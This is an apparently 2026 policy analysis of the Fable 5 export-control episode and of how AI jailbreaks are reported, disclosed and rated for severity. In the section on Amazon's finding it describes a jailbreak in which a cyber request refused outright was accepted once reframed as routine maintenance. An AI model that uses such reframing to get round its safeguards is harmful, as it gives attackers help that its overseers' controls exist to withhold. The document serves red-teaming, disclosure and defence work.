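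Amazon's researchers were testing Fable 5 in the same week. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that they found a way to get information that could help a cyberattacker, and that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

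An Anthropic source said the government telephoned the company at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic argued that the technique was simple and worked on other models, and it left both models running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the directive covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had withdrawn both models for everyone.

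Lutnick apparently wanted that result. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, he replied "That's the point" when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him the order meant the model couldn't remain available.

### Where the accounts differ

The administration's case comes mainly from a post by David Sacks, a White House adviser and its former AI czar, described in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Anthropic made its case that Friday in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and unnamed people on both sides have given the press more details.

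| Question | The administration's account | Anthropic's account | What is established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the jailbreak serious? | Yes, it gave access to a cyberweapon | No, it exposed minor flaws that other models also find | The technique worked on the code Amazon tested; Amazon's report isn't public |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Officials asked it to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused | The government demanded withdrawal within 90 minutes and gave no details of the threat | Anthropic left the models running until the directive arrived |
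| How long did the parties talk first? | For hours, starting early on Friday | The 90-minute demand came without warning | Both versions rest on unnamed sources |
| Had a group linked to China used the jailbreak? | Officials suspected so, according to unnamed sources | The White House never raised this in talks about the jailbreak | Nobody has published evidence of it |

Amazon has said very little. Its spokesperson said that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't discuss those conversations. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a claim in Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on Fable 5. Thezvi quotes a Wired reporter who was told that Amazon tests such models regularly, and a Financial Times report that Jassy had raised broader concerns about frontier models. Jassy may well have done both,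 as Herrera and Nolan's sources say he did. Outsiders still can't tell whether the government commissioned the test, or whether officials understood how limited the finding was.

Anthropic's complaint that it received no details is weaker than it appears, because Amazon had already told it about the technique, and Anthropic seems to have shared the report with an outside expert before the directive arrived. Anthropic could have offered to pause the model for a few days while someone checked how far the technique went. Thezvi ridicules the government's reasoning but still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down and argued afterwards, if only for practical political reasons. The government's demand that Anthropic fix the model or withdraw it was hardly reasonable either, since 90 minutes is too short to train and test a new classifier, which left withdrawal as the only option.

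The jailbreak may have been only part of the reason for the directive. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency had wanted emergency controls before the launch. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic was also in court with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. Sacks denied that the earlier disputes had anything to do with the directive.

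### What the weaker models could do

Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, appears to be the only outside expert who has read Amazon's report. Anthropic chose her and gave her the copy. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the task as ordinary maintenance. They then turned its output into test scripts in several manual steps.

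Moussouris says this wasn't a bypass, because defenders need a model that can repair code and test the repair. She is right about that need, but Fable 5 had refused to examine the same code a moment earlier, so the researchers got something the safeguards were set to withhold. Anthropic later called it a borderline case in which the technique reached only into the safety margin.

Anthropic mainly argues that the technique gave an attacker nothing new. The company reports that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

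This is good evidence that the reported answers were harmless. If a criminal could get them from Kimi K2.7, which the United States can't withdraw, blocking them in Fable 5 protects nobody. Anthropic ran the test itself, but outsiders with the report could easily repeat it, and Amazon and the government both reviewed the evidence with the company before the controls ended. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* describes an open letter in which dozens of security professionals made the same argument. The letter is weaker evidence than it seems, because by Moussouris's account the colleagues who signed it knew what other models could do but hadn't read Amazon's report, so they didn't know exactly what Fable 5 had done.

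The comparison doesn't show what the technique could have done with harder code. Amazon's test code contained flaws that weak models could find, so even a technique that unlocked everything Fable 5 could do would have produced the same unremarkable results. Finding out whether the technique unlocked more would require testing it on code with flaws that weak models can't find.

There is some reason to worry that the technique would also work on flaws that are harder to find, because a request for routine maintenance looks the same in either case. The classifiers blocked one wording and allowed another for the same code, which suggests they were responding at least partly to the wording. They might still have stopped the model once it began to describe a serious flaw or write a dangerous exploit, since they also check outputs. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos,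 but its published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

Thezvi proposes an experiment to settle whether the reported technique meaningfully helps attackers. Testers would take real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People who didn't know where the flaw was would try to exploit it, some using Fable 5 with the technique and others using the two weaker models. If the Fable 5 group did no better, the technique would have given them no meaningful gain. He expects that result because an attacker would still have to work out the flaw from the repair and build the attack without the model's help. That is a reasonable guess, but Anthropic's account of its tests includes no such experiment, and neither the company nor the government seems to have published one.

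The AI Security Institute had jailbroken Fable 5 before its launch, so any official who wanted a model that nobody could jailbreak already had grounds to object.

### The repair and the return

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials were demanding guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and wrote that talks with Anthropic had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

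In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the answers aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. That figure doesn't cover other ways of disguising the same request.

Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, experts in Lutnick's own department thought highly of the safeguards in place when he issued the directive. But this is Anthropic's summary of their opinion, and the company gives no details of CAISI's methods or results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* repeats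 the summary without a separate source. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Lutnick publicly confirmed his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't publish a rate. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. If Anthropic's figure is right, she was wrong about the first part, at least for the reported technique, but the second part held up better. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she points out that coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. Anthropic had in effect agreed to block more of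 what it had just described as routine defensive work. It reduced these interventions only with later changes to its safeguards.

techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* carries a Reuters summary of Lutnick's letter of 30 June. By his account, Anthropic also agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity.

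Anthropic's own list is more specific. For models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, the company promised to give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, with staff to help them. It also promised to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, let them test the new safeguards it builds in response, and provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research. These promises are useful for independent testing, but Anthropic set no minimum testing period and didn't promise to delay a release if the testers found a serious fault.

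### The missing scale, intake process and rule

Sacks called the jailbreak serious and Anthropic called it minor. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. The two may have been judging different things, since a narrow jailbreak can still be serious. Anthropic and CNAS have each since proposed a scale that scores breadth and danger separately.

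The government also had no standing process for receiving the report and checking it. The Treasury Secretary learned of the technical finding from a chief executive's telephone call, and other companies called whichever officials they knew. CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive such reports, reproduce the technique and its variants, and try them on other developers' models before anyone decides what to do. In this case, testing other developers' models would have provided Anthropic's comparison from a neutral source, and trying variants on harder code could have answered the question that the comparison left open. Anthropic opened a reporting programme for outside researchers when it brought Fable 5 back, but a developer's programme can't provide the neutral judgment that officials lacked.

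There was also no rule for when the government should act. An executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary testing process, but thezvi notes that it wasn't due to begin until 31 July. Lutnick turned to export law. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that this law was never designed for public AI systems that people use over the internet. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government. That rule is based on capability and doesn't specify what kind of jailbreak would justify withdrawing a model after release. Later in June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, which again wasn't based on a published standard.

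The best argument for acting first is that officials couldn't know on 12 June how far the technique reached. If it had given access to all of Mythos's capabilities, attackers might have used it during a week of careful testing, whereas the government can reverse a suspension. But the suspension also hurt security by taking Mythos 5 away from the defenders who were using it to find and repair flaws, although the reported problem was with Fable 5's safeguards. Thezvi also notes that it cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the few bodies able to test a fix. And since every model has some narrow jailbreak, a government that treats any such report as an emergency could suspend any model at any time.

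A sensible rule would probably allow a short emergency pause but require the government to tell the developer what the technique is, test its reach by a fixed date, and restore access if the technique adds little to what other models offer. CNAS suggests matching the response to the severity of the jailbreak, from patching it to limiting access to verified users and, in the worst cases, cutting off public access. Lutnick instead reserved the right to require licences again "should circumstances change", which could cover almost any future jailbreak.

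## Receiving jailbreak reports and agreeing on publication

Amazon's researchers could take their jailbreak directly to Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive could raise it with the White House. Most people who find a jailbreak have no such contacts, so they depend on the reporting channels developers offer and on what developers let them say afterwards.

The usual approach, coordinated disclosure, comes from computer security. The person who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company and publishes the details after the company has fixed it, or after an agreed delay. Many software companies also run bug bounties, which pay for reports.

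### What a reporting channel needs

Suppose a customer discovers that the bookshop's assistant reveals the endings of books to anyone who asks for a quiz. He needs a public address to send his report to, because a note left with the cashier may never reach whoever maintains the assistant. The shop should also publish the channel's scope, meaning the kinds of flaw it wants reported. The scope would include spoiled endings but might exclude rude remarks about an author.

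The customer needs a safe harbour, a promise that the shop won't ban or sue him for testing in good faith within its rules. Without one, he could be punished for admitting in his report that he tried to get the culprits revealed. The shop should acknowledge the report within a few days and set a deadline for fixing the fault or explaining the delay. If it dismisses the quiz trick as trivial, he should be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the first decision. He and the shop should also agree early about what he may publish and when.

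Running such a channel takes a lot of staff time. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, which broadly welcomed OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties. They recommend that a company define the scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before inviting outsiders, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also warn that sorting reports can be expensive and that a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company's software bounties receive 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and that the average report is three times as long, now that AI agents help to find flaws and write them up.

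### What the developers offer

The table compares the main channels for reporting jailbreaks. The entries for Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) and the terms of Anthropic's cyber programme come from an August 2026 article in AI Frontiers by Rich Barton-Cooper of the research organisation MATS and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI.

| Channel | Who can use it | Jailbreaks it covers | Top reward | Terms for publication |
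|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal ones that reveal detailed information about biological threats | $35,000 | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, cyber programme | Anyone | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | Allowed once the researcher has agreed the timing with Anthropic |
| Anthropic, e-mail | Anyone | All kinds | None stated | None specific to jailbreaks |
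| OpenAI, biology bounty | Accepted applicants | Universal ones that defeat a set biology challenge | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Google, feedback in the product | Any user | All kinds | None | None stated |
| xAI, e-mail | Anyone | All kinds | None stated | None stated |
| Meta | No channel named | Excluded from its disclosure programme | None | None stated |

The two biology bounties give researchers the clearest permission to test. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives participants the test questions and free access to a guarded model for authorised red teaming. In July, OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty permanent and doubled the top reward. The previous version, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), had promised $25,000 to the first person whose single prompt got answers to all five test questions. Someone who got four answers could receive only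 a smaller award, at OpenAI's discretion.

A report of an exceptional software flaw can now earn more than three times OpenAI's reward for a universal biology jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026). But the ordinary base reward for a critical flaw in a core product is at most $30,000, so comparing the top rewards overstates the difference.

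Researchers outside the biology bounties are less certain of a reward. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty that covers prompt injection but excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may still reward a flaw outside the listed categories if it leads directly to harm and has a discrete fix. A serious cyber jailbreak might qualify, but the researcher can't know that before reporting it.

In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic promises safe harbour and an acknowledgement within three business days to people who report security flaws. The policy excludes adversarial testing of models but gives a separate e-mail address for reporting jailbreaks. The rules for Anthropic's security bounty are similar. A researcher therefore can't tell whether the safe harbour covers the testing that produced a jailbreak, which Anthropic could clarify by adding one sentence.

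These arrangements are weakest on deadlines and appeals. Neither Anthropic's rules for its biology bounty nor OpenAI's announcement sets a deadline for fixing a jailbreak or offers a way to appeal the company's decision. Anthropic also asks people who report security flaws to wait for its written notice before publishing, but sets no limit on the wait. It appears to be stricter with other companies. According to Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*, from January 2027 Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 90 before disclosing serious flaws that Claude finds in their software.

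### The criticism by Barton-Cooper and Gleave

Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that many developers have no proper channel for jailbreak reports, that the existing channels require too much secrecy, and that the companies grade the reports themselves.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave have some direct evidence that channels for reporting jailbreaks are missing. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper e-mailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave also tried Google's feedback tools. A user can mark a response as unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and has nowhere to describe the technique that produced it. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, reports that companies dispute the severity of its findings and set their own timetables for repairs.

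Anthropic publishes an address for reporting weapons jailbreaks, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave go too far when they write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere safe to report one. But an address is of little use if nobody answers, as the xAI case illustrates. Testing for harmful answers also usually breaks a developer's usage rules, so the researcher may still be taking a legal risk.

The complaint about secrecy is stronger. Anthropic lets participants in its biology bounty disclose that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need permission to discuss any jailbreak, even one Anthropic has fixed. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. If a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model, the finder may not be free to warn the competitor. Anthropic explicitly allows such warnings in its cyber programme and for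 ordinary security flaws, so its rules are most restrictive for biology, where a jailbreak that works on several companies' models could do the most harm.

Secrecy also makes the companies' test results harder to interpret. Developers cite unsuccessful bounties as evidence that their safeguards are strong. If participants can't discuss their successes, outsiders depend on the developer to publish the bad results. Anthropic has voluntarily published some awkward results, including the successful attacks in its 2025 demonstration.

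Some researchers may refuse to take part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a commenter on the GPT-5.5 bounty who was interested in the work but thought a non-disclosure agreement was "a lot to ask". Those who refuse may post their jailbreaks on social media or sell them.

A company that advertises how well its safeguards held has a reason to grade a successful jailbreak as minor. The finder has a reason to want it graded as severe, since that brings more money and attention. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish their grading rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leaders' approval, and would have to include those cases in published statistics. This seems a modest request, especially as the industry has begun to draft shared grading scales. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes one from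 the Frontier Model Forum.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that some companies ignore reports for fear of lawsuits, because a written warning could later help a victim prove negligence. Legal scholars have described this incentive, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't show that it explains why any particular company didn't respond. Outsiders couldn't tell whether a company was avoiding legal risk or had too few staff to handle reports.

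### The developers' reasons

Google objects to treating jailbreaks as a bounty problem at all. Its rules (Google, 2023) excluded harmful content that users generate in their own sessions but included prompt injections that affect a victim's account. This distinction makes sense if a bounty exists to protect customers from attackers, but it fits weapons jailbreaks badly because the people in danger may never have used the product.

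Google kept the exclusion when it launched a separate AI bounty in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company's view that a reward programme isn't "the right format" for content problems. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we’re securing the AI frontier*, explain that feedback sent from inside the product records the model version and the context, which Google's safety staff need to diagnose the behaviour and carry out long-term training across the whole model.

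Those are good reasons to collect the details, but a reporting form could do that too. Not every repair needs long-term training, either. Anthropic took less than three weeks to train a classifier against the technique in Amazon's report. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* announced plans to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks and other flaws outside the bounty. The grants could produce useful research, but they don't help an outsider who has already found a jailbreak.

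The volume of reports is probably a better reason for caution. Anyone can get a chatbot to write something objectionable, and a programme that paid for every such case would bury the serious reports. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information easy to find with a search engine. A developer could use a similar rule to keep a public channel manageable and still accept jailbreaks that give real help with weapons or cyberattacks.

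Keeping a jailbreak confidential until it is fixed is easy to defend, because many more people could misuse the model once a working prompt is public. A company also has reason to protect its test questions and the details of its classifiers, which would help the next attacker. Some details may need to stay secret even after the fix, because a small variation on the old prompt may still work. These reasons don't require a permanent ban on disclosing that a jailbreak existed, roughly what it unlocked and how long the company took to fix it.

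### How far jailbreaks resemble software flaws

Coordinated disclosure suits jailbreaks in some ways. The developer needs private notice so that it can act before criminals learn the technique. It also needs a deadline, because a company that can postpone publication indefinitely has less reason to act quickly. Publication then lets customers judge the product and other researchers look for related faults.

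The comparison with software flaws is weaker for repairs. A programmer can often remove a flaw by correcting the faulty lines, but retraining a classifier against a jailbreak does not guarantee that the jailbreak will stop working. The rule "publish after the fix" is therefore ambiguous, since the researcher and the company may disagree about whether the jailbreak has been fixed.

Published jailbreaks are also easier to use than most published software flaws. An attacker may need considerable skill to turn a description of a software flaw into a working exploit, but he can simply paste a jailbreak prompt into a chat window. He may still need skill to use the answer.

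Developers of hosted models can change the safeguards for every user at once, while a software company has to wait for customers to install an update. This is a reason for shorter delays before publication. It doesn't apply to models whose weights are public, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, however long publication is delayed.

A jailbreak may also work on several companies' models. A flaw in a shared software component can similarly affect several companies' products, but companies can usually find out which of their products contain the component. The only way to find out which models a jailbreak works on is to try it on them, and doing so may break each company's rules.

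Suppose a technique works on three models, and their developers take 3, 10 and 45 days to repair them. If the researcher publishes after the first repair, the other two models remain exposed for 7 and 42 days. If she waits for all three, the slowest developer determines when she can publish. A common deadline of 60 days would give all three developers time to finish their repairs, and would still let her publish if the third did nothing.

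### What to publish and when

A researcher can publish some facts about a jailbreak without publishing the jailbreak itself. The bookshop's customer has three main options.

| What he publishes | Bookshop example | What the public gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The assistant can be made to reveal most endings | Customers know that the safeguard failed | A reason to start looking |
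| Class of technique | Requests for games get past the safeguards | Other shops can test their own assistants | A much shorter search |
| Full prompt | The exact request for a quiz | Anyone can check the claim | A working jailbreak |

If the jailbreak only reveals a novel's ending, he could reasonably publish all three once the shop has had a few weeks to act. The order matters more for a universal jailbreak that gives real help with biological weapons. The researcher should first send the developer the full prompt and enough of the transcript to reproduce the failure. If the technique may work elsewhere, she should warn the other developers at the same time, unless she has signed an agreement that prevents it.

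A researcher who finds a jailbreak can usually disclose first that it exists, once the developer has had time to respond. She should wait to publish the class of technique until the affected companies have repaired their models and someone has tried variations. The full prompt may never be safe to publish. She can still show it to government testers and established researchers, as FAR.AI does with its working jailbreaks, so that the public doesn't have to rely on her word or the company's.

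This makes the deadline less of a threat. A software company knows that a researcher may publish everything on day 90, but the developer of a jailbroken model knows that a responsible researcher will never publish instructions for getting help with a nerve agent. If the developer ignores her, she can still tell other developers and officials, and then announce that the jailbreak exists and that the developer didn't respond. The embarrassment may be enough to get a reply, but she has less leverage than a software researcher.

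The developer can also confirm the jailbreak, say when it was fixed, credit the finder and warn competitors. If it writes its own general description of the technique, it can check for details that would help attackers. Google will go further with software flaws by automatically publishing on its site any report that is submitted from 1 December 2026 and earns at least $10,000, no sooner than 30 days after the fix. A developer could automatically publish a short summary of each serious jailbreak, though it would be unwise to publish the prompts under the same rule.

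### Transluce's two categories

Transluce, an evaluator, applies different disclosure rules to different flaws. It defines a security vulnerability as a reproducible fault that is widely considered undesirable, could meaningfully help malicious people cause near-term harm, and has a specific, feasible technical fix. The category includes universal jailbreaks and the most severe weaknesses in cyber and biological safeguards. Transluce will generally tell the developer about these first and publish within 60 days, unless the two agree on a longer delay because the developer is trying in good faith to fix the flaw. It may also warn other developers whose models could be affected.

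Most other problems count as behavioural flaws, such as sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily), manipulation, and responses that endanger a user's mental health. Transluce decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the company is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public. If a chatbot encourages vulnerable people to harm themselves, for example, parents may benefit from knowing at once, and criminals gain little from the news.

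The distinction is sensible, but the definition of a security vulnerability requires a feasible fix. It therefore excludes dangerous jailbreaks with no known fix, which may need the most careful handling. Transluce partly addresses this gap with an exception that lets it withhold information likely to cause more harm than benefit, especially when nobody can patch the model.

Transluce may also refuse advance notice to developers that offer researchers no safe harbour or have a record of retaliating against them. This gives companies a reason to improve their policies, but if a jailbreak were published unrepaired as a result, it could harm the public as well as the company. The exception for dangerous information should probably take priority in such cases. Transluce also accepts that a binding non-disclosure agreement may override its normal practice, so an evaluator with a good policy can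 still sign an agreement that prevents it from following that policy.

### Sharing reports between companies and governments

Developers recognised early that they needed to warn one another. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* describes a pilot in which AI companies would tell each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them. The Frontier Model Forum has since arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the members to use it routinely and to publish how much they use it. Even if they did, the agreement would leave out companies that aren't members, and an outside researcher couldn't use it to hold a member to a deadline.

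*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a broader system. Researchers would report AI flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules for testing. Developers would accept reports of many kinds of flaw and offer safe harbour, and a shared service would pass each report to everyone it concerns. The standard form is perhaps the most immediately useful of these ideas, because a flaw may be impossible to reproduce if the report omits the model version or the number of attempts.

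Part of that service may now exist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that in July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). CERT/CC has coordinated the repair and disclosure of software flaws since 1988. It can contact several companies about one flaw and publish an advisory afterwards, so no single company can keep the finding from being published. The project is at an early stage, and developers' cooperation is voluntary.

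Barton-Cooper and Gleave would eventually like a clearinghouse for jailbreaks. It would check the identity of people who submit reports, grade the findings by a common standard and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once. After a limited delay, it would help researchers publish, pay them from a fund supported by the developers, and release figures on how often each model failed and how long fixes took.

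This would fix most of the problems they describe. But a clearinghouse would hold a large collection of working jailbreaks, which criminals and foreign intelligence agencies would want to steal. It would need to store the prompts securely, delete dangerous answers it no longer needed, and limit how many staff could read this material. Its funding would raise the same questions about independence as payments to outside evaluators. The British agencies haven't endorsed a particular design. They want more research on how to handle attacks that work on several models, what incentives to offer, and how open the programmes should be.

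CNAS would have the government coordinate disclosure instead. Besides checking reports, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) would share what they learned across the government and authorise publication in a way that limits the security risk. They would also meet developers monthly to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. Officials with that experience would have been better able to judge Amazon's report in June.

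A government can investigate threats that a private clearinghouse can't, but researchers may hesitate to let it decide what they publish. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers to gather intelligence, so it might want to keep a useful jailbreak secret. CNAS doesn't explain whether a researcher could publish without authorisation, or how long officials could delay publication. It would probably be better to send most reports to an independent coordinator, which would alert the government when a jailbreak gave serious help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks. Officials could then ask for a longer delay, but they should have to give a reason and an end date.

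## Rating how serious a jailbreak is

A developer that receives a jailbreak report can't decide how urgently to act from the success rate alone. Suppose one trick gets the bookshop's assistant to reveal an ending nine times in ten, but only endings that reviewers have already printed. Another works once in fifty tries and reveals the ending of a novel that comes out next month. The second trick could cost the publisher far more, even though it rarely works.

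Published test results also leave out severity. Gray Swan's per-attempt rates for Gemini 4 Neon are nearly equal, at 5.7% for chemical misuse and 6.2% for biological misuse, but they don't show whether the biological failures would help someone build a weapon more than the chemical ones would. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that a report on jailbreaks was not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. That argument is correct, although Google has an interest in making it.

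Counting jailbreaks doesn't help much either. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports 448 universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, but an attacker who has one of them gains little from the other 447. "Universal" describes how many requests a technique unlocks, not how much harm the answers could do. AI Frontiers warns that more limited jailbreaks are still dangerous if they target high-risk subjects. According to Kumari, Microsoft thinks people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as whether someone gained unauthorised access to a system, and not by the technique alone.

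The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a common scale in computer security, rates the severity of software flaws out of ten. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that Anthropic explicitly modelled its proposal for rating jailbreaks on CVSS.

### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale in July 2026, after Fable 5 returned. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other partners. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes the aim as measuring a jailbreak's outcomes and impact, not just whether one is possible. The five levels are None (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) and Critical (CJS-4). A rater scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to determine its level.

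The first axis is capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools and information they already have. A jailbreak gets the maximum of 4 if misuse would have severe consequences and the jailbreak either produces expert-quality work or greatly speeds up experts. Unreliable answers lower the score. If a model reports 100 flaws and only three are real, the attacker still needs the expertise to pick out those three.

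The second axis is breadth, the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.

The other two axes concern how soon the jailbreak could cause harm. Ease of weaponisation measures the effort and skill needed to turn a known technique into a working attack. The skill here is with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill in hacking, so a jailbreak can score high on one axis and low on the other. For example, a technique might give expert hackers a new capability but need a prompting specialist to operate it. Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

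Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If each level were five times as serious as the one below, one Critical jailbreak would be as serious as 125 Low ones. A company that published only the average level of its jailbreaks could therefore hide a Critical one.

Adding the scores makes sense on such a scale if each point on an axis also represents a multiplication. A jailbreak that helps each attacker twice as much and reaches twice as many attackers does roughly four times the damage, and adding the logarithms of two numbers is equivalent to multiplying the numbers. The method fails for a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new. It doesn't matter how many attackers have such a jailbreak, but the sum would still include points for being public and easy to use. Anthropic therefore rates any jailbreak with zero gain CJS-0, without further scoring.

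Otherwise, the total gives a provisional level, which raters can use their judgement to raise but never to lower. They might raise it if a single answer is dangerous enough to need a response by itself, if the developer can't fix the weakness soon, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with others that haven't been fixed.

The discoverability axis needs a more precise definition. A technique gets the full score if it is so easy to find that it might as well be public, and zero if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential. A technique that a researcher found in an afternoon and reported privately fits both descriptions. Zero would be the wrong score, because a criminal could also find it in an afternoon.

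### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Its four components are capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, which closely resemble those of Anthropic's draft. Like that draft, the framework covers only cyber jailbreaks. According to Kumari, the Forum will test it on different jailbreaks and is taking public comments until 21 December.

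Ferreira reports that raters score each component from 0 to 3, and that capability gain sets a minimum and a maximum for the final rating. A jailbreak that gives attackers a great deal of new help therefore can't get the lowest rating, even if it is awkward to use, and one that gives them almost none can't get the highest, even if it is widely available.

In Anthropic's draft, only a gain of zero has a special effect, so a jailbreak with a small gain could collect enough points for breadth, ease and publicity to outscore a secret one that helps experts a great deal. That ranking may sometimes be right, since thousands of novices with a modest advantage can do more damage than one expert with a large one. The Forum's ceiling limits how far the number of users can make up for a small gain. This makes it harder for a trivial trick that goes viral to get an inflated rating, but it may underrate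 a popular, easy-to-use tool for petty crime.

### CNAS's axes and 0DIN's score

CNAS published its proposal in June, while Fable 5 was still offline, and wrote it for the US government rather than for developers. It also has four axes, but no numbers and no rule for combining them.

Universality is the range of prompts a jailbreak works on, from a single prompt, to many prompts in one domain, to many prompts across several domains. Diffusion is how widely the jailbreak can be used, from a technique that one sophisticated team can use to a prompt that anyone can copy from the internet. "Unlocks" is how dangerous the resulting content is, from mild or already available content to content that enables severe harms otherwise out of reach.

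CNAS's other axis, depth, has no direct counterpart in the two industry scales. It distinguishes jailbreaks that work for a single answer, those that survive a long conversation, and those that work while the model carries out a long task as an agent. The difference mattered for Fable 5, where the AI Security Institute had a jailbreak for single questions within hours but took days to extend it to longer agentic tasks. Raters using Anthropic's scale could account for depth under capability gain, but CNAS rates it separately, so raters are less likely to overlook it.

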